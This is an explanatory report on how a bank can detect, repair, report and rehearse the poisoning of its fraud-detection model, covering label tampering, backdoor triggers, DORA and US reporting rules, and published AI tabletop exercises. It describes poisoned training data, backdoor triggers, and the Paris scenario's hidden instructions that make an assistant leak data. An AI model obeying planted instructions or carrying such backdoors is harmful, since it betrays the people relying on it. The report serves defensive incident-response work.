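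These experiments used neural networks. Banks that use boosted trees have less need for unlearning because they can usually retrain quickly. Even a bank with a large pretrained network can often retrain with little compute. If the attacker corrupted only fraud labels, the bank can return to the pretrained network and repeat the fine-tuning. It has to repeat the pretraining, which takes much more compute, only if the attacker corrupted the payment histories.

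### Tests before release

CoSAI recommends validating a retrained model against performance and fairness thresholds before full launch, but leaves the thresholds to each organisation. The example bank could start with its trusted set, where the repaired model should again catch about 20 of the 25 frauds from the damaged segment, up from 10. If the bank has identified a backdoor trigger, it should also add the trigger to copies of known frauds and check that the repaired model still flags them.

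The next test uses 100 recent frauds from the damaged segment that were not in the training data. The bank could require the repaired model to catch at least 72, two standard deviations below the usual 80. A healthy model would fail by chance about 2% of the time, and a half-repaired model with 60% recall would pass about 1% of the time. The bank should also check that the model flags about the usual 200 genuine payments in that segment, because a model can catch more fraud by flagging more payments overall.

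The bank then runs the repaired model alongside the corrupted one for several days without acting on the repaired model's scores. The two models' results should differ on about ten payments a day in the damaged segment. If they hardly differ there, the repair has probably failed. Many differences elsewhere would suggest that the repair has changed something it shouldn't have.

Finally, the bank can release the model to a random tenth of its customers. It would expect about 40 alerts a day from them, so it would quickly notice a surge in false alarms. But in two weeks this group would have only about ten frauds in the damaged segment, too few to measure recall reliably. A staged release therefore mainly protects against software faults and excessive blocking.

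### Past payments, customer histories and other models

The corrupted model accepted about 40 extra frauds in each of three periods, or 120 in total, worth €60,000. Customers have reported some of them. The others are still in the bank's records as genuine, so the next model could learn from them even after the bank repairs the labelling tool.

To find these frauds, the bank rescores the payments it accepted during those six weeks. The repaired model may have trained on some of them with the label "genuine" and learned to accept them, so the bank should score each period with a model trained only on other periods. If that model flags as many payments as the old healthy one did, it will flag about 420 in the damaged segment that the corrupted model accepted, including the 120 frauds. At five minutes each, analysts can review them in 35 hours. They will still miss the frauds that a healthy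 model would have accepted.

The bank also has to remove each newly found fraud from the customer's history. For the customer whose average transfer a thief had raised to €327, this returns the average to €300 and makes the thief's account count as a new recipient again. The bank has to make the same correction in the training data, because it computed the features of her later payments from the false history. It then retrains the model, rescores the records, and repeats the process until it finds few new frauds.

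Other models may have learned from the same records. The bank can use the hash of each affected snapshot to find every training run that used it, including runs for reference models and models in other departments. That search won't find a model trained to imitate the corrupted model's scores, so the bank also needs a record of which models learned from other models' outputs. It needs to check any artificial frauds it created with the help of the corrupted model. It also needs to check the trusted set if staff added payments to it during those weeks using labels from the altered tool, because otherwise it would be testing the repaired model against the same false labels.

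## Reporting to supervisors, customers and other institutions

The deadline for reporting an incident may pass long before a bank knows what corrupted its model. In the EU, the example bank might have to notify its supervisor within hours about a fault that cost 120 customers money. The US federal rule probably wouldn't require it to report the same incident. The rules are hardest to apply when nobody has broken into a system and thieves have only sent payments that the bank labelled "genuine".

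### When an incident is "major" in the EU

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required EU banks and payment firms to report major incidents since January 2025. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident that affects critical services is major if an intruder has gained access that may lead to the loss or alteration of data, or if it crosses at least two of six thresholds. A fraud model almost certainly supports a critical service, because firms need authorisation to provide payments.

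Take the six-week fault in the example bank's damaged segment, with its 120 extra frauds worth €60,000.

| Threshold | Example bank | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of the service's clients, 100,000 clients, or 10% of daily payments | 120 frauds; 10% of daily payments is about 7,100 | No, unless every payment the model scored counts as "affected" |
| Media coverage or repeated complaints from different clients | 15 complaints a week in the segment instead of 5 | Probably |
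| Longer than 24 hours | Six weeks | Yes |
| Impact in two or more member states | Depends on the segment | Unclear |
| Damage to data that harms the business or its compliance | False labels made the model miss fraud | Yes, if someone changed them without authority |
| Costs and losses above €100,000 | €60,000 plus the cost of the response | Likely |

A poisoned model will nearly always cross the duration threshold, since few banks could find and repair the fault within a day. Only one more threshold then has to be crossed. The regulation sets no minimum number of complaints, and the cost threshold is easier to reach than it looks, because the bank has to count stolen money it is liable for, compensation, extra staff, lawyers and forensic specialists, and can't subtract money it recovers. At the example bank, just over €40,000 in such expenses would take the total past €100,000.

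The bank must also treat two smaller incidents as one major incident if they occur within six months, have the same apparent cause and together meet the test. Two batches of false labels from the same analyst could qualify.

The duty to report is less clear when a gang's frauds entered the training data as genuine. DORA defines an ICT-related incident (one involving information and communication technology) as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems. For banks and payment firms, DORA also covers unplanned events that harm payment data or services, whether or not they are ICT-related. If a model retrained on corrected labels catches the missed frauds, the example bank has evidence that its payment service failed in an identifiable way, and reporting seems the better reading. The bank could still argue that nothing unusual has happened, because it misses 400 frauds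 every two weeks. The regulation does not settle the point, and the reading that favours reporting might also make a severe case of drift reportable.

### The EU deadlines

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires a bank to send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident. If the bank classifies it as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from that decision. The bank must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notification, even if nothing has changed, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report. Banks get no extra time at weekends for the first notification or the intermediate report.

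Suppose the example bank discovers the altered labelling tool at 10:00 on a Friday and classifies the incident as major at noon. It must notify its supervisor by 16:00. If it does so at 16:00, the intermediate report is due by 16:00 on Monday.

It is harder to say when an alarm about recall makes the bank aware of an incident. Such alarms sometimes go off by chance, so a single one is hardly enough, but a second, independent sign might be. The bank should record when each sign appeared and why it did or didn't classify the incident as major, because a supervisor may later ask why it waited.

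The first notification describes the incident, how the bank discovered it and which thresholds it crossed. It includes the origin only if the bank knows it, and the root cause goes in the final report. A bank can therefore notify early without claiming that anyone poisoned its model, and can reclassify the incident later if it proves to be non-major.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore

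US banks must notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a "notification incident" has occurred. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2023), such an incident must actually harm an information system or its data, and it must materially disrupt or degrade the bank's operations or be reasonably likely to. The rule remained in force in 2026, according to eCFR's *Authority, purpose, and scope*.

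*Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2021) explains that incidents count "from whatever cause", so the bank doesn't need to prove an attack. But a loss must be material to the whole organisation, and the example bank's extra €20,000 every two weeks would hardly qualify. If recall fell to 50%, the extra loss would be €300,000 every two weeks, which might be material for a small bank but not for a large one. The 36-hour limit also starts only when the bank concludes that a notifiable incident has occurred, whereas the EU's 24-hour limit starts when the bank becomes aware of the incident.

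Suppliers have a separate duty to warn a bank about an incident that materially disrupts or degrades certain services, or is likely to, for four hours or more. A supplier could send bad fraud scores without any interruption, and it is debatable whether that counts as degraded service. A company that only sells lists of fraudulent accounts may fall outside the rule. A bank should therefore require its suppliers by contract to report any tampering with labels or training data.

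New York's cybersecurity regulation gives financial firms 72 hours to report certain acts or attempts to gain unauthorised access to a system, disrupt it or misuse it. A firm must report one if it is likely to cause material harm to the firm's operations, or if it affects the firm and the firm has to notify another authority.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to report significant irregularities in their records immediately, whether or not there is evidence of fraud. This rule suits false labels better than one that depends on an intrusion. Firms must also report significant suspicions that an employee has been dishonest. The UK authorities have consulted on separate incident-reporting rules with their own thresholds, so a bank needs to check which rules are in force.

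The Monetary Authority of Singapore allows only one hour from discovery to report an incident, and requires an analysis of the cause within 14 days. Its rule covers security breaches and failures of critical systems that have a severe and widespread effect on operations or materially affect service to customers. A fault in one small segment would probably not qualify. If it did, the bank would have little time to analyse the cause, since measuring recall alone takes about ten days.

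The table applies these tests to the damaged segment, with the false labels arising in three different ways.

| Rules | Intruder alters the labelling tool | Analyst falsifies verdicts | Bank accepts a gang's frauds as genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (DORA) | Report | Probably report | Unclear |
| US federal | Probably no report at this scale | Probably no report at this scale | Probably no report at this scale |
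| New York | Report if another authority requires notice | Report if another authority requires notice | Probably no report |
| UK | Report if significant | Report if significant | Unclear |
| Singapore | Probably no report at this scale | Probably no report at this scale | Probably no report |

Other reporting duties may still apply. US banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect an employee of a crime, however small the amount. Under EU data protection law, unlawfully altering personal data can be a breach even if nobody outside the bank has seen it.

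### Refunding and informing customers

EU law requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment whether or not anyone poisoned the fraud detection model. The bank must do so by the end of the next business day after it notices the payment or the customer reports it. The main exception is when the bank suspects fraud by the customer and informs the authorities.

The bank therefore can't wait for complaints. Suppose customers have reported 70 of the 120 extra frauds, and analysts find the other 50 when they rescore old payments. The bank owes those 50 customers €25,000 in total, and each refund is due one business day after an analyst confirms the fraud. A recorded reply of "yes, this was me" doesn't prove that the customer authorised the payment, because a thief may have controlled her phone.

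Many victims make the payment themselves after a criminal deceives them. EU refund rules have generally treated these payments as authorised, which weakens the customer's claim. In the UK, the sending and receiving firms must normally share the cost of reimbursing such victims, up to £85,000, for domestic bank transfers. US federal law limits customers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, but the limits depend on how quickly the customer reports, and the bank's formal duty to investigate starts with that report.

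DORA also requires a bank to tell clients about a major incident that affects their financial interests and about the bank's efforts to limit the harm. The example bank could tell each of the 120 customers that it failed to stop a fraudulent payment and has refunded them, and list the accounts they should check. It doesn't need to explain data poisoning or name a suspect. If false labels led it to block honest customers or report them to other firms, it also has to correct the records about them.

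### What the rules ask of the model itself

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI, but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from that entry. According to the Act's introduction, fraud detection systems provided for by EU law should also not count as high-risk. A model that only scores payments for fraud is therefore not subject to Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to have measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

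The exemption depends on how the bank uses the model. If the bank also used the fraud score to decide who gets a loan, the score could become part of a creditworthiness assessment. The high-risk duties would then apply from 2 December 2027, the date set by the 2026 amendments. DORA applies in either case.

The US banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 2011 guidance. The OCC also plans to ask banks about their use of AI. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers conventional machine learning but not generative AI or AI agents. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for not following it.

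The guidance asks banks to assess the quality of their data, test models on data from other periods, compare predictions with real outcomes and monitor performance. It also warns that several models may rely on the same data. It doesn't mention poisoning. Comparing predictions with outcomes works only if the outcomes are recorded correctly. If the example bank has labelled a missed fraud "genuine", the comparison counts the model's error as a correct prediction.

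It doesn't require a fallback model either, but it says a bank with an urgent need may use a model before completing validation, if the bank pays more attention to the model's limits and, for example, restricts its use or monitors it more closely. This would support using an older model in the damaged segment for two weeks while the model risk team tests it.

Supervisors have asked for more detail about newer kinds of AI. The OCC's November framework for generative AI and agents has 16 components, and National Law Review mentions testing controls and keeping records that let a bank reconstruct important AI actions. A bank could do both for its fraud model, alongside the incident procedures that the US Treasury's February framework recommends.

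Banks may face more questions from examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, has asked for comments on how its technology examinations should assess incident response and AI threats, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Khaleej Times reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

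### Warning other institutions

If an intruder has altered one bank's labelling tool, other customers of the tool's supplier may have the same problem. In its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA encourages companies to share such information. The playbook, which grew out of two tabletop exercises, is voluntary and includes checklists for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Banks can also warn each other through FS-ISAC.

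A useful warning gives other banks something they can check. The example bank could describe how the altered tool changed labels, when the earliest known false label appeared, and how analysts' notes revealed the problem. The bank should also name the tool and version, list the accounts that received the money where the law allows, and say what it doesn't know. Another bank could then check its own labels against its analysts' notes the same day. The warning should leave out victims' names, the model's thresholds and the exact segment the bank monitors.

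A bank that reports early may mistake drift for poisoning or accuse an innocent supplier. The report could also alarm customers or reveal to criminals what the bank can detect. But if the bank waits until it is certain, other banks may retrain on the same false labels in the meantime.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some privacy and liability claims when they share cyber threat data with each other or the government. The law lapsed briefly in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has extended it only until 11 December 2026, and a bill passed by the House of Representatives would extend it to 2035, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports.

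The Treasury's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, relies on the same protections, according to industry groups quoted by Federal News Network. It is meant to help companies and agencies find and patch vulnerabilities quickly. That would help with a flaw in a labelling tool, but when a gang makes payments to corrupt a model's training data, there is no vulnerability to patch. It is also unclear whether a description of those payments counts as cyber threat data under the 2015 law. US banks may instead be able to use section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which protects registered institutions that share information about suspected money laundering, including the proceeds of fraud.

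In the EU, DORA lets financial firms exchange threat information within trusted groups. A bank can also voluntarily tell its supervisor about a significant threat that hasn't yet caused an incident. If the example bank found an unused backdoor in a supplier's model, it could describe the trigger, the possible losses and the steps it had taken. Other banks could then look for the same trigger before anyone used it.

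## What published AI exercises have rehearsed

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident talk through their decisions while a facilitator reveals a scenario step by step. Each new piece of information is called an inject. Government agencies and financial groups have held several exercises about AI since 2024, and two of the published scenarios involve a model trained on poisoned data. One is about an email filter and the other about an airport's security cameras. A bank can borrow a lot from both, but the model faults they describe are much easier to notice than a few dozen missed frauds.

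### CISA's email filter

The US cybersecurity agency CISA held its first AI exercise in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours on it, according to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024). CISA named Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that took part.

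The scenario is available on CISA's web page about the exercises, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. An organisation blocks malicious email with an AI filter that it trained on a poisoned open-source dataset. The poisoned data gave the filter a backdoor, so it lets through any message that contains a hidden trigger phrase. Phishing rises on day 4, and the players learn the cause on day 8. The filter is off by day 21, when the board receives a briefing.

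This is the published scenario closest to a corrupted fraud model. The attacker wants the model to accept something harmful, and the false records came from a source the organisation trusted. A bank could replace the dataset with labelled payments from a supplier, and the phrase with an unusual combination of payment fields, and most of the scenario would still work. To investigate, a security team can look for what the phishing messages that got through have in common. A fraud team can do the same with missed frauds, although a combination of fields is harder to spot than a phrase.

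Some of the government players joined only for the last of the exercise's three modules, without knowing what had happened, so the others had to explain the incident to them. A bank would face the same problem if it called in an executive on the second day to choose a containment measure. Her decision would depend on whether the fraud team could separate what it had confirmed from what it suspected.

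### CISA's second exercise

In the second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure firms that were adopting AI tested a draft of CISA's collaboration playbook. According to the published playbook, the exercise took place in September 2024 and its scenario was set in the financial services sector. The data company Scale AI hosted it, and about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises combined, according to CISA.

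This exercise may be the most useful one for a bank because of its sector, but in September 2025 CISA's web page still offered only the first exercise's scenario. The sector alone doesn't show whether the players dealt with poisoned data, a fraud model or something else, such as a customer chatbot that leaked account details. A bank that wants to reuse this exercise's scenario would have to ask CISA or a participant for it.

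### The airport in Paris

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI prepared an exercise for the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The players, specialists in security or AI from different organisations, sat in groups with a moderator and received a new inject roughly every ten minutes. ANSSI has published the moderators' material. *AI & Cyber* (2025) outlines the exercise, and *Situation Information file & guiding questions* contains the script with every inject and question.

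An invented supplier, NeuralForge, provides an open-source office assistant called Alfred and also sells models that analyse camera footage. For the first 80 minutes the players deal with Alfred. Researchers find a flaw that lets attackers steal data by hiding instructions in text that Alfred reads. Attackers use it to take confidential documents from a trading firm, NovaTrade Capital, demand money and publish some of the files. NovaTrade, the only financial firm in the scenario, is therefore a victim of data theft, and none of its own decisions go wrong.

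The story then moves to an airport, with these injects:

| Time in the room | What the players learn |
|---|---|
| 4:00 pm | The press links the airport to the leak. The airport denies using Alfred and says it uses only the supplier's camera models |
| 4:15 pm | Camera staff report more false alarms than they can handle |
| 4:25 pm | The camera system detects armed people and orders an evacuation, but nobody is armed |
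| 4:30 pm | Recordings show people waving strange symbols at the cameras shortly before the evacuation |
| 4:40 pm | The supplier reports that an attacker had poisoned its training data, so that the symbol sets off the alarm |

According to the final inject, poisoned training data also caused Alfred's flaw, although ANSSI's outline mentions poisoning only for the camera model. The airport had truthfully denied using Alfred, but it was still exposed because the same supplier had trained both products. After an incident at a supplier, a bank should therefore ask both whether it uses the affected product and which of the supplier's models were trained on the affected data.

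The players have little time to be unsure of the cause, because the supplier explains everything 25 minutes after the first false alarms and the symbols appear only five minutes after the evacuation. The script's timeline also has an error. In the story, staff report the false alarms at 4:30 pm on day 6, but the supplier explains them at 1:30 pm that day. This hardly matters in a general discussion, but a similar error could lead players to the wrong cause in a fraud exercise, where they have to compare the dates of updates, label changes and losses.

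Many of the questions are about general practice, such as how an organisation should better protect its models. This suits players from different organisations, who have no shared procedure to test. Two questions would work well at a bank: how the players would search past data for an attack that has already happened, and whether their business impact analysis (the study of how losing each activity would affect the organisation) covers their AI systems. None of the questions covers when the airport can trust the cameras again, or what should replace the model until then.

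The backdoor also does the opposite of what a thief would want, because it makes a model raise alarms about harmless people. An evacuated airport is impossible to overlook, and the equivalent attack at a bank would block a competitor's customers, who would complain within hours. But when a fraud model accepts a payment it should have stopped, the bank sees an ordinary payment.

### Australia's guide for small teams

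In January 2026, Australia's National AI Centre published *Test your scenario*, a facilitator's guide for business and organisational leaders, who don't need to be experts in AI or technology. Three to five people spend an hour on one of three scenarios: a chatbot misleads customers, a recruitment tool may be discriminating against applicants, or a grant application written with AI contains false citations. None of the scenarios involves an attack on a model.

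The guide is still useful for its advice on vague answers. If a player says "We would check the policy", the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. Players at a bank are likely to say "We would roll back the model", and the facilitator could ask which version they mean, who may approve the rollback and how they know that version is clean.

The centre also tells facilitators to steer discussion away from how the AI works and back to accountability. This would be a mistake in a poisoning exercise. The executive accountable for rolling back to an older model needs to know that it may have learned from the same false labels, and the data scientists need to explain this in terms the executive can use. They would not have that conversation if the technical discussion were held in a separate session.

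### Exercises in the financial sector

Financial firms rehearse cyberattacks regularly, but their published AI exercises have mostly treated AI as the attacker's tool. The information-sharing body FS-ISAC (2024) announced a half-day exercise in Atlanta on 27 October 2024 about criminals who use deepfakes and trading algorithms to undermine confidence in banks. It invited staff who work on AI, investment liquidity and brand reputation. An article published by UK Finance, the British banking association, describes a similar exercise that FS-ISAC held for banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The article recommends training staff, preparing customer messages in advance and building relationships with social media companies. Of these measures, prepared messages would help most with a corrupted fraud model, because a bank may have to contact victims before it can explain what went wrong.

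Later FS-ISAC exercises moved to other subjects, with one on a cloud outage scheduled for 5 October 2025 and one on undersea cables for 1 March 2026. The securities industry's Quantum Dawn VIII combined a hurricane, a severed transatlantic cable, an outage of market infrastructure and a state-sponsored cyberattack, according to Protiviti's *SIFMA’s Quantum Dawn VIII After-Action Report*. More than 1,000 people took part. *From Theory to Pressure* (2026), by the security company Fortinet, reports on a third exercise about AI-enabled crime and covers impersonation, compromised suppliers and ransomware.

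FS-ISAC's *Exercises Overview* lists a tabletop exercise on attacks against payment systems, which could be a starting point for a bank that wants to rehearse with outside help. The response team practises assessing a simulated attack and choosing a response under pressure, and can compare its survey answers with anonymous results from other firms. FS-ISAC also designs exercises for individual members, which could include a poisoned model.

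Public authorities have concentrated on the financial system as a whole. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the Bank of England, in an April 2026 letter to Parliament, described simulations in which AI trading agents all sell at once and deepen a market fall. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) describes plans to model how lenders would fare if AI destroyed large numbers of jobs. On 18 May 2026, G7 finance ministries, central banks and supervisors rehearsed for a large cross-border cyberattack, focusing on incident response, recovery and communication between authorities (G7 Cyber Expert Group, *G7 サイバー・エキスパート・グループによる 2026 年クロスボーダー協調演習実施*, 2026).

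Upcoming G7 exercises may come closer to covering data poisoning. In October 2026 the group's finance leaders agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks and to revise their manuals afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. Private firms may take part, depending on the scenario. One possible scenario is an attack on AI-related infrastructure, according to LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. Poisoning a model at a supplier that serves many banks would be such an attack.

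Individual banks seem to have practised little. KPMG (2026) surveyed 150 UK banking executives, and 93% believed they could keep their business running through a large AI disruption. However, 26% had never tested an AI failure scenario, so at least 19% were confident without having tested one. Another 47% had done so only once. The survey covered AI failures in general, so probably far fewer banks have rehearsed a poisoned fraud model.

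### How the scenarios compare

| Exercise | Players | First evidence | Is the cause ambiguous? | Do players restore a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, first exercise | Technology firms and government | More phishing | Until day 8 | No, the filter is off on day 21 |
| Paris | Security and AI specialists | Too many false alarms | For 25 minutes | No |
| Australian guide | Three to five staff, executives or board members | Misleading output or doubts about fairness | Partly, but nobody suspects an attack | No |
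| FS-ISAC, deepfakes | Bank staff in security, liquidity, AI or communications | False media about a bank | Little doubt about the type of attack | No, the bank's models are not at fault |

The lessons participants reported are mostly about cooperation. Cisco, which took part in a CISA exercise, stressed early information sharing, the security of open-source models and libraries, and trust between companies and government. In Lucas's *Thoughts*, another participant praises the exercise but finds "information sharing" too broad a goal. He suggests asking what each organisation lacks, and suspects that companies stay silent because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits, not because they lack a channel. His approach is more useful to a bank because it identifies specific details to share. A second bank that uses the same labelling tool needs to know the tool's version and the date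 of the first false label, and the affected bank's lawyers can decide before an incident whether staff may pass these on.

Some participants said that an attack on an AI system needs a different playbook from a typical hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Lucas thinks instead that AI is just a technique, and that each industry can adapt its existing procedures to it. For a fraud model, he is largely right about the first hours, when the bank restricts access, copies logs and informs its supervisor as it would after any intrusion. The repair is different, because correcting a false record in an ordinary database is enough to stop it doing more harm, but a fraud model keeps what it learned from the record until the bank retrains or replaces it.

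These accounts are participants' impressions. They don't cover how long teams took, which decisions they got wrong, or whether anyone later handled a real incident better. CISA did use the exercises to develop its playbook.

### What is missing for a fraud model

The largest omission from these exercises is label delay, the time it takes a bank to learn which transactions were fraudulent. An employee can recognise a phishing email the day it arrives, and the airport's staff can see at once that nobody is armed. Four days after the bad update, the example bank's model has missed about 17 frauds in the damaged segment instead of the usual 6. If customers have reported 30% of them, the bank knows of about five, when it would normally know of one or two. Chance alone would produce five or more about 3% of the time, so a bank watching 100 segments would often see such a count somewhere. A realistic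 inject for day 4 would therefore be a slightly high count of reported frauds in one segment, which most players would be right to ignore.

The published scenarios also tell the players the cause. In Paris the supplier announces it, and in CISA's scenario it is known by day 8. A bank would have to find the cause by comparing retrained models, and could still be unable to tell drift from poisoning. Players who know that the exercise is about poisoning won't take drift seriously, so they never practise distinguishing the two, which is the hardest part of the diagnosis. They also don't practise stopping honest customers' payments without knowing why the model is failing.

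Switching off the model is much easier in these scenarios than at a bank. An organisation without its email filter can warn its staff and rely on other defences for a while, and guards can watch the airport's cameras themselves. The corrupted model's fault costs the example bank €20,000, but if the bank switched the model off and accepted every payment, it would lose €780,000 more every two weeks than if it kept the model running. Players who have learned from the email scenario to switch off a suspect model would make the bank's loss far worse.

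Neither poisoning scenario includes an upcoming model update, so the players never have to decide whether to halt retraining. Both scenarios also have attackers from outside the organisation. At a bank, the person who changed the labels might be an analyst or engineer whose help the investigators need, and the players would have to decide what to tell that person.

Most importantly, no published scenario makes the players choose between earlier versions of a model when some of those are corrupted too. In the example bank's six-week incident, the three newest versions all had the fault, so going back one or two versions would have replaced one corrupted model with another.

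## Designing, running and scoring a tabletop exercise

A bank that wants to rehearse choosing between corrupted models has to write its own scenario, but it can follow existing guides to designing exercises. NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) covers exercises for computer systems. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), from the US emergency management agency FEMA, covers exercises of every kind. Their examples include fires, power failures and chemical spills, which people notice at once. A corrupted fraud model keeps running and looks almost normal, so a bank has to adapt each step of the design.

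### Decisions and players

Planners first choose what to test. FEMA recommends specific, measurable objectives, and breaks a performance target into a task, its scale and a time limit. The example bank's target could be to halt the training job and all pending model launches within 20 minutes of the first warning.

The exercise should cover decisions that the bank must make before it knows the cause. Finding out whether someone poisoned the model would be a poor objective, because the tests that could settle it take days and the players would only be guessing. Four decisions are enough for a three-hour exercise: whether to halt retraining, what evidence to save, which model to use and whether to notify the supervisor. The organisers of an Irish exercise with more than 200 participants warned against testing too many things at once, according to the review *Educating, training, and exercising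 for infectious disease control*.

Grance and colleagues recommend that senior managers and operational staff hold separate exercises before a joint one. Separate exercises are harder with a fraud model, because the executive can't choose a version until the data scientists explain which ones were trained on false labels. The example bank could brief the two groups separately and then bring them together. It invites a duty manager from fraud operations, a data scientist, a data engineer, the head of security, a model risk specialist, a lawyer, someone from customer communications, and the executive who decides on rollback.

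A facilitator leads the discussion and a data collector records it. An exercise on a fraud model also needs a data scientist who knows the scenario's figures, because players will ask for more results than a script can list, such as how many of last week's frauds an older model would have caught. The data scientist can't also be a player, which is a drawback for a small team.

CISA (2023) describes the setting of a tabletop exercise as informal and stress-free, and FEMA wants facilitators to remind players that nobody will be blamed for their decisions. This reminder is particularly important when the scenario involves altered labels, because a player may run the system that altered them. The facilitator should say at the start that no real employee is under suspicion.

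### The hidden timeline

Grance and colleagues advise keeping the scenario short, because players tend to spend their time dissecting a long one. Half a page is enough for the players, but the planners need much more. FEMA uses the term "ground truth" for the scenario details that must stay consistent. It lists the ground truth document under live exercises, but a tabletop exercise about a model needs one too, because the players will compare dates.

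In the example bank's timeline, day 0 is the Monday on which the story begins:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −150 | The bank trains a model that it later archives |
| −55 | The bank installs a new release of its supplier's labelling tool, and false labels begin |
| −41 | The bank freezes the first snapshot that contains false labels |
| −40 | The first faulty model goes live |
| −30 | The surviving access logs begin |
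| −26 and −12 | Two more faulty models go live |
| 0 | Someone notices the complaints |
| 2 | The next update is due |

The bank has kept only its three newest models and the archived one.

The dates depend on each other. If the planners moved the release to day −42, the first snapshot would contain only a day or so of false labels, and the model trained on it would probably work. An attentive player would then rule out the release, and the rest of the story would make no sense. The planners should recalculate the whole timeline whenever they change a date.

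In this timeline, either an intruder or a mistake by the supplier could have made the release store false labels. The planners write an ending for each cause and toss a coin before the exercise to choose one. The invitation should announce an exercise about "a problem with the fraud model", without mentioning data poisoning, so that players seriously consider drift as a cause.

### Preparing the evidence and the injects

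The evidence should look like the bank's ordinary reports, including their noise. If only one of 100 segments moves on a chart, the answer is obvious, so a few others should also be high or low by chance. The latest fraud counts should be incomplete, as real counts are when some complaints have yet to arrive. The bank can generate realistic figures on a test system by altering labels in a copy of its data and training a model on that copy. FEMA advises marking every document as exercise material. Otherwise, a colleague who found a page about altered labels might mistake it for a real incident and call the supervisor.

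For each inject, Grance and colleagues list the time, the sender, the recipient, the channel and the text. The planners should add the action they expect and the age of the data, and make sure that each inject works whatever the players have already done. For example, if a colleague is due to propose retraining but the players have already halted it, the colleague can ask them to lift the halt instead.

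Grance and colleagues say planning takes at least one month for a simple exercise and three for a complex one. The example bank would probably need three, because it has to produce the data. They suggest two to four hours for an exercise with senior staff. Two may be too few, since two hours proved too short to be really effective in one programme in the infectious disease review. The example bank's three-hour exercise has a 10-minute introduction, 135 minutes for the six injects, a 10-minute break after the third, 10 minutes for the ending and 15 for the debrief.

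### The six injects

The errors described here are predictions, because no published exercise has used a scenario like this one.

**Inject 1 (complaints)** comes at minute 10, which is 9:00 on Monday in the story. The duty manager receives a chart of complaints in one segment. Customers made about five a week until six weeks ago and have made about 15 a week since. In the latest report, recall for the whole bank is 78%, compared with the usual 80%. The facilitator asks what the bank should do today.

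In a good answer, the duty manager halts retraining and pending launches, which the playbook allows after a single warning. The players start a log and ask how many frauds in the segment the model has caught and missed, because more complaints could just mean more fraud. The best teams also notice that the rise began three updates ago, so the two previous models are suspect too. The most likely error is to decide that 78% is within the normal range and wait for the next report.

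**Inject 2, minute 30: drift (Monday, 14:00).** The data scientist's team tells her in a memo that recall in the segment has fallen from 80% to 40%. The bank began offering a new kind of transfer there seven weeks ago, so the team blames drift and wants to retrain the model tonight on the newest payments. The players don't know that these payments contain about 60 more false labels. The facilitator asks, "Do you approve the update?"

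The players should accept that drift is possible, but refuse to retrain until someone has compared the labels with the case system. Waiting a day costs about €1,400 in extra fraud, and the duty manager can hold payments in the segment in the meantime. Players who see retraining as routine may approve it without checking the data. Others may reject drift outright because they expect an attack. Drift is the wrong explanation in both endings, but the memo's argument is reasonable and could be right in a real incident.

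**Inject 3, minute 55: altered labels (Tuesday, 10:00).** The comparison finds 60 payments that analysts recorded as fraud but that are labelled "genuine" in the live model's training snapshot. All are in the damaged segment. The bank had previously compared only the totals, and a count of 1,940 frauds instead of 2,000 had not stood out. The log shows that a service account, used by a program rather than a person, changed all 60 labels while copying the analysts' verdicts overnight. The facilitator asks what the players will do in the next hour, and in what order.

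Security should copy everything on the playbook's evidence list before anyone suspends the account or corrects a label. Suspending the account also stops honest verdicts from reaching the training data, but this does no harm while retraining is halted. The players should also request the same comparison for older snapshots and note the time, since a second sign of trouble may trigger a reporting deadline.

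The data engineer will be tempted to correct the 60 labels immediately, which could destroy evidence of how they changed. Players may also accuse the employee who maintains the account, although the log identifies only a program.

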